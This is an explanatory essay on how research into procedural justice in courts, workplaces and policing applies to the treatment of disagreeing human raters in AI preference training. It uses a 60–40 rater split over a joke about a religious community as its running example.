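# Procedural justice and the treatment of disagreeing raters in AI training

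## How raters' judgments train a model, and what makes a procedure fair

Companies train AI chatbots partly on people's judgments of their answers. A person, called a rater, reads two or more answers to the same question and says which is better, and the company adjusts the model to give more answers like the preferred one. Raters often disagree, sometimes because one of them has made a mistake and sometimes because they hold different values. The company can then side with the majority, record the disagreement, ask another rater, or stop giving work to a rater who keeps dissenting.

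Procedural justice is the fairness of how people make a decision, not of what they decide. Psychologists and legal scholars have studied it since the 1970s, mostly in courts, policing and workplaces. They study which features of a procedure people regard as fair, and why people often accept a decision that went against them if they think the procedure was fair. Few researchers have tested these findings in AI training, so most conclusions about how the findings apply to raters are inferences from other settings.

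### From a rating to a model's behaviour

A large language model first learns to continue passages plausibly from an enormous body of writing, and it also picks up the abuse and falsehood in that writing. Developers then use human judgments to change which continuations are likely. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides it into four steps: raters rank outputs, someone combines the rankings of different raters, developers build a scoring model from the result, and the scores guide further training.

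Before any of this, designers choose the items to be rated, such as single answers or pairs of answers. They decide who may rate, how many people see each item, and whether those people answer yes or no, rank, or write freely. They also write the instructions, and the wording matters. Coyne contrasts asking which output "best fits company policy" with asking whether most people would find it offensive. The same rater could honestly give different verdicts, because they would be giving the company's judgment in one case and reporting the public's in the other.

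Designers commonly check ratings in two ways. They mix in gold questions, whose answers they have fixed in advance, and a rater who misses too many may lose the work. They also calculate inter-rater agreement, which is how often raters give the same judgment, usually corrected for chance. Neither check establishes that the ratings measure what the designers intended. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications on the quality of rating work and interviewed ten researchers who had done it, nearly all of whom had also managed it. They warn that raters can agree while all misreading the concept in the same way.

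Harvey and colleagues trace rating problems to five sources: error (such as a misclick), ambiguity (a vague instruction), impossibility (an item that lacks the information needed to judge it), subjectivity (a difference in taste) and the identity of the rater (a difference in background). All five can look the same in the data, as a rating that differs from the expected one. Any of them can lower a rater's score on gold questions, though only the misclick is plainly the rater's fault.

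An aggregation rule turns several raters' judgments of an item into what the model trains on. In an invented example, a user asks for a joke about a small religious community. Answer X is a cutting joke, Y is a gentle one, and Z is a polite refusal. Of 100 raters, 60 rank the answers X, Y, Z, from best to worst. The other 40 rank them Y, Z, X, because they like the gentle joke best and would rather have no joke than the cutting one. In pairwise comparisons, X beats both Y and Z by 60 to 40, and Y beats Z by 100 to 0.

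What becomes of the 40 depends on what the designers pass to the next stage, the reward model. This is a separate model that learns from the ratings to give any answer a score. The usual design rests on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, in which the gap between two scores fixes the predicted chance that a rater prefers one answer to the other:

chance that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

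If A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 50 percent, and it approaches 100 percent as A's score rises further above B's. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted chances fit the ratings as closely as possible.

If the designers pass on all 100 comparisons, the gap that best fits X and Y alone is the natural logarithm of 60/40, about 0.41. With that gap, the reward model predicts that a rater will prefer X 60 percent of the time. If the designers first reduce the comparisons to a single majority verdict, the training data show only that X beat Y, just as they would if all 100 raters had agreed. A wider gap always fits a single verdict better, so only the other items and the limits of training keep the gap from growing.

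In the last step, the main model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the main model towards answers with high scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from where it started. An increasingly popular alternative, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the main model directly on the pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Someone still has to choose the raters, instruct them and decide what to do when they disagree, so Coyne applies nearly all of the analysis of RLHF to DPO as well.

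AI models can now rate answers, as well as people. A model can compare two answers against a list of written principles, and developers can use its verdicts just as they would a person's. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, described such a method in 2022 and called it Constitutional AI. It used AI verdicts instead of human ones to judge harmfulness, while people still compared answers for helpfulness. For mathematics and code, developers can often do without a rater's judgment and reward answers that pass an automatic check.

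It is hard to say how far AI raters have replaced human ones as of late 2026. Coyne observes that developers' technical reports often give only partial reasons for how they handle ratings, or none, and Harvey and colleagues point out that many research papers do not describe their rating process at all. The safest reading seems to be that the replacement is partial. Coyne, writing in 2026, still calls RLHF the dominant method of its kind, and the researchers whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed in late 2025 described human rating projects in law, education and general machine learning. People also write the principles that AI raters apply, and human ratings remain an obvious way to check whether an AI rater judges as its designers intended. The disagreement over the cutting joke remains when an AI does the rating, but the choice between the 60 and the 40 falls to whoever writes the principles.

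### Fair outcomes and fair procedures

Distributive justice concerns who gets what. *Organizational Justice*, Colquitt's (2012) review of workplace research, defines it as the degree to which a decision follows the allocation norm that suits the setting. The norm may be equity (reward in proportion to contribution), equality, or need. Procedural justice concerns how the decision maker reached the decision. Both differ from outcome favourability, which is whether the decision went the way a person wanted. Colquitt cites hundreds of studies in which people's sense of fairness differed from their satisfaction with the result.

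Airport noise illustrates the difference between distributive and procedural questions. *Aircraft Noise Distribution as a Fairness Dilemma* (Hauptvogel, Bartels and colleagues, 2021) lists several ways to share out noise among residents. An airport could spread it evenly, spare children and the sick, match each household's noise to the benefit it draws from the airport, or shield as many people as possible by exposing a few to very loud noise. These are distributive choices, and a preliminary study cited in the paper found no significant difference in how fair people thought they were. The procedural questions are who draws the flight paths, what information they use, and whom they hear from before deciding.

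The same distinction applies to the joke. Whether one community should have to put up with cutting jokes is a distributive question, while who did the rating and what happened to the 40 are procedural ones. The procedural questions matter especially here because there is probably no independent standard that makes X or Y the right answer. The philosopher John Rawls used the term "pure procedural justice" for cases in which only the procedure can make an outcome just. Much rating work does have an independent standard, so an answer that gives the wrong date for a treaty is wrong even if it wins a fair vote.

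### Accounts of what makes a procedure fair

The psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker began the modern research in the 1970s by distinguishing process control, which is influence over the evidence and arguments on which a decision rests, from decision control, which is influence over the result. MacCoun (2005), in *Voice, Control, and Belonging*, classifies familiar ways of settling a dispute by who holds each kind of control. In bargaining, the parties keep both. In mediation, they give up some process control to a third party but can still refuse the result. In an idealised adversarial trial, they present their own case and a judge or jury decides. In an inquisitorial procedure, they give up both kinds of control.

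Raters do not fit neatly anywhere on that list. They supply the judgments behind the result, but they have little control over the process because the designers choose the items, frame the question and set the form of the answer. Raters have even less control over the decision. Each rater of the joke has one vote in a hundred, which the designers can discard.

According to Sevier (2020), in *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure*, Thibaut and Walker went on to argue that the right division of control depends on the kind of dispute. In a "cognitive conflict", typified by scientific inquiry, everyone gains from the correct answer, so an investigator with full control should look for it. In a "conflict of interest", one side's gain is the other's loss and the parties will not agree that any solution is correct. The parties should then control how their own case is presented, even though self-interest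 may lead them to slant the facts. Thibaut and Walker put all litigation in this second category.

That last step looks too sweeping. In Sevier's experiments on legal cases, members of the public saw a murder trial over who committed the crime as far more about truth than about justice. They were also more likely to consider a tribunal legitimate when its procedure suited the purpose of the dispute. MacCoun doubts that disputes can be divided this way in practice. The division still seems useful as a rough guide to rating, since the treaty date and the joke call for different handling, but a single item can easily contain both kinds of question. An answer about immigration may include a wrong figure and a contestable opinion, and one overall rating doesn't separate them.

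The social psychologist Gerald Leventhal drew up six rules for any procedure that allocates something: consistency, bias suppression, accuracy, correctability, representativeness and ethicality. Colquitt's summary leaves out representativeness, while *The Effects of Organizational Justice on Positive Organizational Behavior*, a later workplace study, includes it and explains it as representing the concerns of all the recipients. Leaving it out would be a serious omission for rating work, because this rule bears most directly on whose views reach the model.

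Tom Tyler, a psychologist at Yale Law School, has done most to shape the field since then. His four elements of procedural justice are voice, neutrality, respect and trustworthy motives. In *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, he groups the first two under the fairness of decision making and the last two under the fairness of personal treatment. This emphasis on treatment broke with Thibaut and Walker, who thought that people want process control because it improves their chances of a good result. Tyler and the psychologist Allan Lind argued that people also learn from a procedure where they stand in a group, so they value a hearing and courtesy for their own sake. Later experiments on voice tested this claim. In an interview on *Common Law S4 Ep 4*, a University of Virginia School of Law podcast, Tyler said that Thibaut and Walker might not recognise the field they had founded.

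Other writers separate courtesy from explanation. Colquitt distinguishes interpersonal justice (respect and propriety) from informational justice (truthful and adequate explanations), and *How do We Know When We are Treated Fairly?* (2015) groups its rules the same way, with politeness under the first and candour under the second. Whatever the labels, a company can score ratings by a faultless rule and still tell a rater nothing about why it rejected the work.

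None of these lists had AI training in view. Applied to it, they bear on decisions such as the following.

| Rule or element | What it requires | Decision in the training pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Process control (Thibaut and Walker) | People affected can shape the information behind the decision | Whether raters can flag a bad item or add information to a rating |
| Decision control (Thibaut and Walker) | People affected can shape the result | What weight each rating has in aggregation, and whether designers may overrule it |
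| Consistency (Leventhal) | The same procedure for all people and over time | Whether all raters face the same instructions, gold questions and grounds for removal |
| Bias suppression (Leventhal) | Decision makers keep self-interest and prejudgment out | Who writes the gold answers, and who rules on complaints about them |
| Accuracy (Leventhal) | The decision rests on correct information | How designers tell a mistake from a real difference of view |
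| Correctability (Leventhal) | A working way to change a wrong decision | Whether a rater can contest a rejection and have the rating restored |
| Representativeness (Leventhal) | The procedure takes in the concerns of everyone affected | Whom the company recruits, and whose ratings survive its filters |
| Ethicality (Leventhal) | The procedure meets prevailing moral standards | Pay, privacy, and exposure to disturbing items |
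| Voice (Tyler) | A chance to put one's view, whether or not it changes the result | Whether raters can explain a dissent before a rating is final |
| Neutrality (Tyler) | Decision by relevant facts and stated rules, without favour | Whether the company states its scoring and aggregation rules and keeps to them |
| Respect (Tyler) | Courtesy, and regard for people's rights | How the company words its rejections and removals |
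| Trustworthy motives (Tyler) | The decision maker listens sincerely and tries to do right | Whether the company tells raters what it did with their dissent |

The rules can conflict. A company that scores every rater on the same gold questions satisfies consistency. But if its staff based the gold answers on their own sense of humour, the questions violate bias suppression, and a strict pass mark will remove many of the 40 and leave the panel unrepresentative.

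### Fair to whom

MacCoun notes that procedural justice researchers now mostly study people subject to a procedure, such as litigants and employees, and give less attention to those who carry it out. Raters belong to both groups. Like jurors, they help settle something for other people, and, as with employees, a company accepts or rejects their work. It is therefore necessary to specify who is owed fairness at each step.

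Raters have a claim to fair treatment as workers. Decisions about pay, rejected work and removal from the pool affect them, and research on workplaces is the nearest guide to how they will react. The groups whose views raters represent have a different claim. Suppose that most of the 40 belong to the community in the joke, or live among its members. If the company discards their ratings, the raters lose a little income, but the community loses its influence on how a widely used model talks about it. Most of its members will never know that the rating took place, so they cannot complain. The model's users are even further removed from the process. The result affects them, but they had no chance to be heard. The closest evidence of how they will react comes from studies of how citizens respond to governments and courts.

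A procedure can be fair to one of these parties and unfair to another. A company might pay its raters well and answer all their complaints, yet recruit every rater from one city. It might assemble a balanced panel and then drop people from it without explanation. Restoring a rater's careless work to be fair to the rater could make the model worse for users.

### Believing a procedure fair, and its being fair

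Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that a decision maker is entitled to decide. Normative legitimacy is whether the decision maker really is entitled, whatever people believe. Nearly all the experiments and surveys in this field measure perceptions. A typical workplace scale, from *Psychometric evaluation of a short measure of social capital at work*, has employees rate their agreement from 1 to 5 with seven statements, including "Procedures are designed to provide opportunities to appeal or challenge the decision". Strong agreement with that statement shows that employees believe they could appeal, but not that anyone reads the appeals.

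Tyler acknowledges this limit. He told the University of Virginia School of Law that the account reports what affects people and is "not a normative model". Drawing on the same research, MacCoun warns that if people value a hearing and polite treatment partly for their own sake, they are easier to manipulate and exploit, because someone can give them both in place of anything more substantial. A company could add a comment box for dissenting raters, thank each of them warmly, and still train on the majority verdict. The evidence from courts and workplaces suggests that this might well raise its fairness scores, at least until the raters learned that their comments had no effect on training.

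Surveys alone cannot establish normative legitimacy, which requires an argument about entitlement. Coyne offers one of the few such arguments that address raters directly. Coyne argues that a lone rater has no authority over a model merely by holding the job, but that a group of raters might acquire some if it were a random or representative selection of the population and the designers had agreed to be bound by its judgments. A panel could meet these conditions without any user having heard of it, and users could approve of a panel even if the company felt free to ignore its verdicts. Projects differ in whether they use raters to exercise authority at all, to supply evidence, or only to extend the designers' own judgment.

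## What experiments in courts, workplaces and policing found

Laboratory experiments provide good evidence that a fair procedure makes people more content with a decision, even when they lose. The evidence is weaker for broader claims, such as that fair treatment makes people work better or see an authority as legitimate. Almost all of the evidence comes from studies of students, employees, drivers and residents.

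### Experiments that fixed the outcome

People may praise a procedure only because they won. To rule this out, experimenters decide the result in advance and vary only the procedure. Thibaut and Walker did so with Stephen LaTour and Allan Lind in *Reactions of Participants and Observers to Modes of Adjudication* (1974). Students played a competitive business game and then faced a mock trial in which they were accused of spying on the other side. In adversarial trials each side had its own advocate, and in the others a single investigator presented the evidence. Students rated the adversarial trials fairer and more satisfying, whether they won or lost.

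Colquitt, Conlon and colleagues (2001) write in their review, *Justice at the Millennium*, that people in a dispute will give up control over the decision as long as they keep control over how they present their case. They describe this as one of the most replicated findings in the field.

People in the mock trials might have valued a hearing only because presenting evidence gave them a better chance of winning. Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested this explanation in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990). An experimenter set students a goal for a task. Some students gave their opinion before the experimenter chose the goal, some gave it afterwards, when it could no longer change anything, and some had no say. Students who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still thought it fairer than those who never spoke did. A feeling of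 control over the goal accounted for only part of the benefit of voice.

In *Employee Theft as a Reaction to Underpayment Inequity* (1990), Jerald Greenberg studied a manufacturer that temporarily cut pay by 15 percent at two plants. Managers at one plant explained the cut fully and with evident regret, while workers at the other got a brief announcement. Theft rose at both plants during the cut, but it rose less where managers had explained it fully. Greenberg measured behavior as well as feelings, which is rare in this field. However, each kind of announcement went to only one plant, so some other difference between the plants could account for part of the result. The better explanation was also both fuller and kinder, and the study cannot separate their effects.

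### Why being heard matters

The goal-setting experiment supports two accounts of why voice matters. Thibaut and Walker's instrumental account holds that people value voice because it gives them influence over the result, which explains why speaking in time was better than speaking too late. Speaking too late was still better than silence, and Lind and Tyler's relational account explains this by holding that people value voice because it reflects their standing in the group. A review led by Cropanzano (2001) adds a "moral virtues" account, in which people care about fairness because they think it is right.

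Other researchers have tried to measure the two motives separately. In two experiments reported in *Self Appraisal 'Voice' and Perceptions of Justice* (2003), people appraised their own written work after being promised more or less influence over how it would be evaluated. Those who valued the chance to give their view tended to think the process was fairer. This fits the relational account, but the finding is a correlation even though it comes from experiments, and people may have valued their say more because they already thought the process was fair.

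In research at the London School of Economics, Posch found evidence against part of the relational account. The data came from a Scottish policing trial and from experiments on people recruited through the paid-task websites Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific. Fair treatment by the police made people see the police as more legitimate by giving them a sense of personal power, not by strengthening their identification with a group. This seems closer to the instrumental account, although a person can feel powerful without having any real influence.

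How much a comment box could help dissenting raters depends on which of these accounts is right. If they want recognition more than influence, and care what the company thinks of them, a considerate reply might be enough.

Some of voice's apparent effect may also come from other things that tend to accompany it. Colquitt and colleagues found that process control, considered alone, accounted for 26 percent of the variation in how fair people thought a procedure was. When they also controlled for fair outcomes, Leventhal's rules (such as consistency and accuracy), respect and explanations, its standardised weight fell to 0.03, compared with 0.30 for Leventhal's rules and 0.26 for respectful treatment. Organisations that listen to people probably treat them consistently and politely too. Adding a comment box to an arbitrary scoring system might therefore do little to make it seem fair to raters.

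### When the process weighs most

People often cannot tell whether a result is fair. Ten dollars may look generous until the recipient learns that a colleague got twenty for the same work. Lind and the psychologist Kees van den Bos developed fairness heuristic theory, which holds that people who cannot judge a result directly rely on the procedure instead. If the decision maker treated them fairly, they assume the result is probably fair too.

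Van den Bos, Lind and colleagues tested the idea in *How Do I Judge My Outcome...?* (1997). Participants did a task and received lottery tickets as a reward. Only some learned how many tickets another participant had received. Having a say in how the experimenter divided the tickets affected satisfaction much more among people who didn't know the other participant's share. Those who knew it judged their own share mainly by comparison.

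How much the procedure matters also depends on the outcome. In *An Integrative Framework for Explaining Reactions to Decisions* (1996), Joel Brockner and Batia Wiesenfeld reviewed 45 samples and found that procedural fairness was more strongly related to people's reactions when the outcome was bad. A good outcome also mattered more when the procedure was poor. In rating work, fair procedure would then matter most to the raters whose work the company rejects. A company that surveys all its raters, most of whom passed, could easily underestimate how much its procedures matter.

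### Performance, commitment and misconduct at work

Companies that buy ratings presumably care about the quality of the work as well as how raters feel. Two large reviews of workplace research are the best guide here. They report correlations, which run from 0 (no linear relation) to 1 or −1 (a perfect one).

In the 183 studies that Colquitt and colleagues pooled in 2001, employees who thought procedures were fairer also reported more trust (a correlation of 0.52) and more commitment to the organisation (0.48). The correlation with performance was 0.30, so the perceived fairness of procedures accounted for about 9 percent of the variation in performance. Performance had a weaker correlation with fair outcomes (0.13) and almost none with polite treatment (0.03).

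*Justice at the Millennium, a Decade Later* (Colquitt, Scott and colleagues, 2013) covered 493 samples. Procedural justice correlated at 0.45 with commitment, across 105 samples and nearly 44,000 people. It correlated at −0.23 with counterproductive behaviour, such as theft, lateness and sabotage. Earlier reviews cited in the paper had reported correlations with task performance from 0.03 to 0.30, depending on the kind of justice and how researchers measured it, so the 2001 figure of 0.30 is at the top of the range.

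The 2013 review used a statistical model to examine how fairness might lead to better work. In the model, procedural justice was associated with a better relationship between employee and organisation, measured by trust, commitment, perceived support and relations with the supervisor. A better relationship was in turn associated with better performance and more voluntary help. The indirect link from procedural justice to task performance was small, at 0.12.

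By contrast, relationship quality accounted for almost none of the link between justice and counterproductive behaviour, while negative mood predicted such behaviour fairly strongly (0.45). Someone who rates items for a few weeks may never develop trust or commitment, but can still be angry about an unexplained rejection. Fair treatment might therefore do more to prevent careless or spiteful rating than to encourage especially careful rating. No study in the review tested this on raters, so it remains a guess.

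These correlations also don't show which way the cause runs. Managers may treat good performers better, and contented employees may rate everything on a survey highly.

### When a hearing fails to help

Robert Folger, a psychologist who did much of the early work on voice, also found that it can backfire. In *Effects of "Voice" and Peer Opinions on Responses to Inequity* (1979), he and his colleagues reported that people were usually more content with a poor outcome if they had been given a say. But when people learned that their peers also thought the outcome unfair, those who had spoken up could be more dissatisfied than those who had never had the chance. Folger called this the frustration effect. One plausible reason is that being invited to speak raises people's expectations, and a peer's agreement makes it harder for them to believe that the decision maker took their objection seriously.

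The frustration effect is compatible with the finding that even belated voice can help. In the goal-setting experiment, students spoke once and had little reason to suspect bad faith. Someone who objects to the same practice every week and sees no change has much better evidence of being ignored.

Strong moral convictions may also limit the effect of fair procedures. For *Understanding Judgments of Fairness in a Real-World Political Context* (2002), Linda Skitka and Elizabeth Mullen surveyed people about Elián González, a Cuban boy whom US federal agents took from relatives in Miami so that he could return to his father. They ran surveys before the raid, after it, and again after the boy had gone back to Cuba. Moral convictions about where the boy belonged were a much better predictor of whether people accepted the outcome than their earlier views on the fairness of the procedure, which predicted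 little.

In *When Due Process Is of No Consequence* (2001), Skitka and David Houston asked people to judge the death of a murder defendant. When the defendant was clearly guilty, people thought the outcome was about equally fair whether the state had executed him after a trial or a vigilante had killed him before one, even though they recognized that the vigilante had bypassed the courts.

In *Does Moral Conviction Really Override Concerns About Procedural Justice?* (2008), Tyler and Jaime Napier re-examined the evidence and argued that fair procedure still influenced people with strong moral convictions. The disagreement seems to be largely about how much influence remains. Either way, a company should not expect a well-run vote to satisfy a rater who thinks the winning answer is morally wrong.

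### From perceived fairness to legitimacy

The best-known evidence that fair procedure builds legitimacy comes from Tyler's survey of Chicago residents, reported in *Why People Obey the Law* (1990). Tyler's team interviewed 1,575 people by telephone in 1984 and interviewed 804 of them again about a year later. People who thought the police and courts had treated them fairly were more likely to regard those authorities as legitimate. People who regarded them as legitimate said they broke fewer everyday laws, such as speeding and littering laws. The second interview let Tyler examine changes over time. But the residents reported their own behaviour, and Tyler did not randomly assign them to fair or unfair treatment.

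In a review for policymakers, Tyler (2015) wrote that this research gave legal authorities "a clear road map" for building public trust. Nagin and Telep (2020), in *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, think this goes too far. They accept that perceived fairness, legitimacy and obedience to the law are associated, but see a lack of evidence that each causes the next. For example, a person who already trusts the police may interpret the same traffic stop more kindly than someone who doesn't.

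Besides objecting that researchers have run too few randomised trials, they argue that views of the police come from "a lifetime accumulation of historical, cultural, community, and familial influences", so one polite encounter is unlikely to change them much. They still think fair treatment is worth having for its own sake. *Reassessing the Relationship Between Procedural Justice and Police Legitimacy* followed young offenders over time and similarly concludes that police fairness has other benefits, but that its effect on legitimacy in this group remains unclear.

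Experiments with imaginary encounters usually produce clearer results. In *'I can see that it's bad for them'*, about 300 people judged a description of either fair or unfair police conduct. Those who saw the fair version rated the police as more legitimate, with an average score of 3.28 compared with 2.80, a difference of roughly half a standard deviation. This is good evidence that conduct can affect judgments of legitimacy, but the difference is probably larger than a real reform could achieve, because the experiment contrasted clearly good with clearly bad conduct and participants had little other information.

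### Field trials in policing

Field trials test whether officers can produce these effects in ordinary work. In Queensland, Australia, researchers randomly assigned 60 roadside breath-testing operations either to normal practice, which took about 20 seconds per driver, or to a longer script. Officers using the script told drivers that they had stopped them at random, described the harm that drunk drivers do, asked for their views on policing and thanked them. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's catalogue of evaluated programmes, reports that drivers who heard the script thought the police fairer and were more satisfied with them. Mazerolle, Antrobus and colleagues, in *Shaping Citizen Perceptions of Police Legitimacy*, found that these drivers also saw the police as more legitimate.

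In Queensland, 17.4 percent of drivers in the script group said that the stop had changed their view of the police, compared with 12.5 percent of the other drivers. This result is weaker than it looks because the question did not ask whether their view had improved or worsened.

Scottish police tried something similar during a road safety campaign in the winter of 2013–14. Officers in half of the country's road policing units carried a card of key messages and gave drivers a leaflet. MacQueen and Bradford (2015), in *Enhancing public trust and police legitimacy during road traffic encounters*, found that perceived fairness and satisfaction fell in these units relative to the others, mostly because ratings rose in the comparison units and barely changed in the test units. Both effects were statistically significant only at the lenient 10 percent level. The trial had no clear effect on general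 trust or legitimacy, though all seven estimates were negative. The trial is therefore fairly strong evidence that the intervention did not help, and weaker evidence that it did harm.

MacQueen and Bradford could not establish the cause but suggest several possibilities. Scottish officers already explained themselves and tried to build rapport, and 85 percent of the drivers who responded described them as completely approachable and friendly, so there was little room for improvement. The card may have made natural conversation sound scripted, and the additions may have kept drivers waiting. Queensland officers, by contrast, were adding conversation to an encounter that had almost none.

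High starting scores cannot be the whole explanation, because *Enhancing Procedural Justness of Encounters Through Substantiation (EPJETS)* (Sahin, Caplan and colleagues, 2025) found gains among drivers who also began with very favourable views. In this trial in two New Jersey cities, officers drew a card at each speeding stop to decide whether to use a new protocol. Trust averaged 4.62 out of 5 with the protocol and 4.47 without it. The gains in trust, cooperation, the legitimacy of the stop and the sense of an obligation to obey ranged from 0.17 to 0.22 standard deviations, which is conventionally considered small. The protocol also gave drivers crash statistics and access to the officer's body-camera footage, so the trial cannot show how much of the gain came from the conversation.

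Weisburd, Telep and colleagues (2022), in *Reforming the police through procedural justice training*, tested a much more intensive programme. They chose 120 high-crime street segments in Tucson, Cambridge (Massachusetts) and Houston, and assigned half of them to officers with 40 hours of training in procedural justice. Observers who did not know which officers had the training rode along with both groups. They scored the trained officers 0.39 standard deviations higher on procedural justice and recorded far less disrespect from them. The trained officers also made over 60 percent fewer arrests, and their streets had 14 percent fewer recorded crime incidents during the trial than the comparison streets.

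Residents of the streets assigned to trained officers became less likely than people on the other streets to say that police harassed people or used too much force, but their ratings of procedural justice and legitimacy hardly changed. Weisburd and colleagues concluded that their findings do not support the standard theory that fairer policing leads to greater legitimacy. They cautioned, however, that trained officers supplied only about half of the policing on their streets in Tucson and Cambridge and about 61 percent in Houston, so residents still met officers without the training.

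The trials also differed in what the researchers randomised and how many people answered their surveys.

| Trial | Unit of randomisation | Survey response | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queensland | 60 roadblocks | 13 percent of drivers | Higher perceived fairness, satisfaction and legitimacy |
| Scotland | 20 police units, in matched pairs | 7 percent of drivers | Relative fall in perceived fairness and satisfaction; no clear effect on legitimacy |
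| New Jersey | 1,423 individual stops | 55 percent of drivers | Small gains in trust, cooperation and legitimacy of the stop |
| US crime hot spots | 120 street segments | About a third of sampled households, but 17 percent in Houston after the trial | Fewer complaints of harassment and force; no clear change in perceived fairness or legitimacy |

Low response rates are a particular problem here because annoyed drivers may be the least likely to return a form. The New Jersey survey had the highest response rate, partly because researchers approached drivers at the roadside.

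Pooled evaluations show similar results. *Procedural justice and forensic mental health* describes a review of 28 studies of police training that included at least one element of procedural justice. People who dealt with police in the training groups had 1.47 times the odds of reporting fair treatment and 1.75 times the odds of reporting satisfaction or confidence. The estimate for legitimacy was similar, at 1.58, but it came from only seven evaluations and was not statistically significant. An effect on legitimacy is plausible, but researchers have not yet established it.

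Other trials give some grounds for optimism. *Shaping Police Officer Mindsets and Behaviors* (Canales et al., 2025) randomised training among 1,854 officers in Mexico City and found improvements on every measure of procedural justice it used. *A field experiment on community policing and police legitimacy* found that brief door-to-door visits unrelated to enforcement substantially improved residents' attitudes to the police. These visits changed the kind of contact people had with the police, whereas the Scottish card changed only the wording used in a traffic stop.

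### Whether the findings carry over to raters

Many raters work remotely and are paid by the task. They can see whether the company accepted and paid for their work, but usually cannot see whether a dissenting rating affected the model. Fairness heuristic theory predicts that people in this position will rely on the procedure to judge the result, so procedure should matter more to them. However, van den Bos's participants knew whether they had been given a say, whereas raters often cannot see how the company combines their judgments. Raters may therefore rely on what they can see, such as unclear instructions or a curt rejection.

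The relational account looks harder to apply to raters. A resident belongs to a city and an employee to a firm, but a rater may not know which company is training the model. If raters do not see themselves as members of anything, recognition from the company should mean less to them. They will also have less opportunity to develop trust and commitment, which linked fairness to performance at work. This probably varies between projects, since a doctor who spends months on a medical project with a named manager is more like an employee than someone who rates ten items and leaves.

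The participants in Posch's experiments are the closest match to raters because they came from websites that also supply raters. The experiments show that such people respond to fair procedure when judging the police, but did not test how they respond to a company that gives them work. The role of personal power in the experiments suggests that raters may value being able to do something practical, such as skip a defective item without penalty, more than a friendly message.

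The frustration effect is a risk for any company that invites comments and ignores them. Raters who never learn what happened to their comments have no direct proof that the company ignored them, which may delay the reaction. But online workers can compare experiences on forums, and Folger's reversal appeared when people learned that their peers also thought the outcome unfair. Moral conviction also limits what a fair hearing can do. In the example of the joke about a religious community, some of the 40 dissenters may just prefer gentler humour, and a fair hearing could reconcile them to losing. Others may think it wrong to mock the community at all, and Skitka's work suggests that the same hearing would do much less to reconcile them.

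Raters paid by the task lose pay if they spend three unpaid minutes explaining a dissent, which was not true of participants in most of the experiments. Scottish drivers may have reacted badly to a longer stop for a similar reason. A short explanation may help where raters now get only an automatic rejection, as the script did in Queensland, but a compulsory form could make things worse if managers already discuss difficult items with raters.

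A rater may also deal with the platform that pays, a contractor that checks the work and the AI developer that uses it. One of them could reform its procedures while the others do not, much as trained officers in the hot spots worked the same streets as untrained ones. Raters might notice the better treatment without changing their opinion of the system as a whole.

None of these experiments measured whether people gave more accurate or honest ratings. Greenberg's study is probably the closest behavioural evidence, because it concerns what workers do after a pay cut. It gives a company some reason to expect less retaliation if it explains a rejection properly, but theft still rose at the plant where managers had explained the cut.

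## Deciding what a rater's dissent counts for

Whether a company wrongs the 40 raters who disliked the cutting joke depends on what it asked them to do. If it asked them to apply the company's own sense of humour, it may correct them as an editor corrects a junior colleague. If it wanted to learn what the public finds offensive, discarding their ratings would distort the result. If it promised that the raters would decide, the majority may outvote the 40, but the company must still count their ratings. Designers therefore need to decide what raters are for before recruiting them or writing the instructions.

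### Extension, evidence and authority

Coyne calls these roles extension, evidence and authority. In the extension role, raters apply the designers' beliefs or preferences to items the designers have no time to judge themselves. A rating is right if it matches what the designers would have said, so designers who disagree with a rating have no reason to keep it.

When a rating serves as evidence, it gives designers a reason to believe something, and they would be irrational to ignore it just because they disagree. It may be evidence about a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is correct, in which case the rater needs relevant knowledge. It may also be evidence about what a community believes or prefers, which can come from a rater who is a good judge of what other people think or who is simply one member of a representative sample, as in an opinion poll.

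When raters have the authority role, their ratings give designers a reason to act because of who the raters are, whether or not the ratings are evidence of anything. Coyne compares such a group to a "mini-legislature", which can settle a dispute without claiming to have found the correct answer. The group's discretion is limited, because its verdict on harmfulness must still reflect some reasonable view of what "harmful" means.

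The 60–40 split over the joke means something different in each role. In the extension role, it suggests that many raters misunderstood the designers, possibly the 60 percent. As evidence of public opinion, the split itself is the finding. In a binding vote, the cutting joke wins unless there is a good argument for giving extra weight to the community it mocks.

The role also affects the rest of the pipeline. Coyne's recommendations come out roughly as follows.

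| Role | Whom to recruit | What to ask | How to check ratings | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | Which answer fits company policy? | Gold questions and inter-rater agreement | A single verdict is usually enough |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this true? | Inter-rater agreement | A single verdict is usually enough |
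| Evidence about public views | A representative sample, or good judges of public opinion | Would most people find this offensive? | Neither gold questions nor agreement | Keep the proportions |
| Authority | A random, representative group | Should the system be unable to produce this? | Neither gold questions nor agreement | Majority rule as a starting point, subject to arguments about fairness |

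Inter-rater agreement is a sensible check only if raters ought to give the same answers. Raters answering as members of a divided public ought not to, so a company that scores them by agreement penalises them for doing the job properly. Coyne treats gold questions as a clear sign of the extension role because the designers supply the answers. That seems slightly too strict, since a gold question about the date of a treaty tests what the rater knows, regardless of who supplied the answer.

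A single majority verdict suits factual questions. By Condorcet's jury theorem, if raters are each right more often than not and make their mistakes independently, a majority is more reliable than one rater. Three raters who are each right 70 percent of the time will produce a correct majority about 78 percent of the time. This reasoning does not apply to public opinion, where the minority in a 60–40 split holds a different view rather than a mistaken one.

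The wording of a question can change raters' answers. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment on judging outfits. People were less willing to say that an outfit broke a dress code than to say that it had the features the code prohibited, presumably because they were thinking about the consequences for the wearer. A company that asks raters for facts and then uses their answers as rulings may therefore get stricter rulings than the raters would have made.

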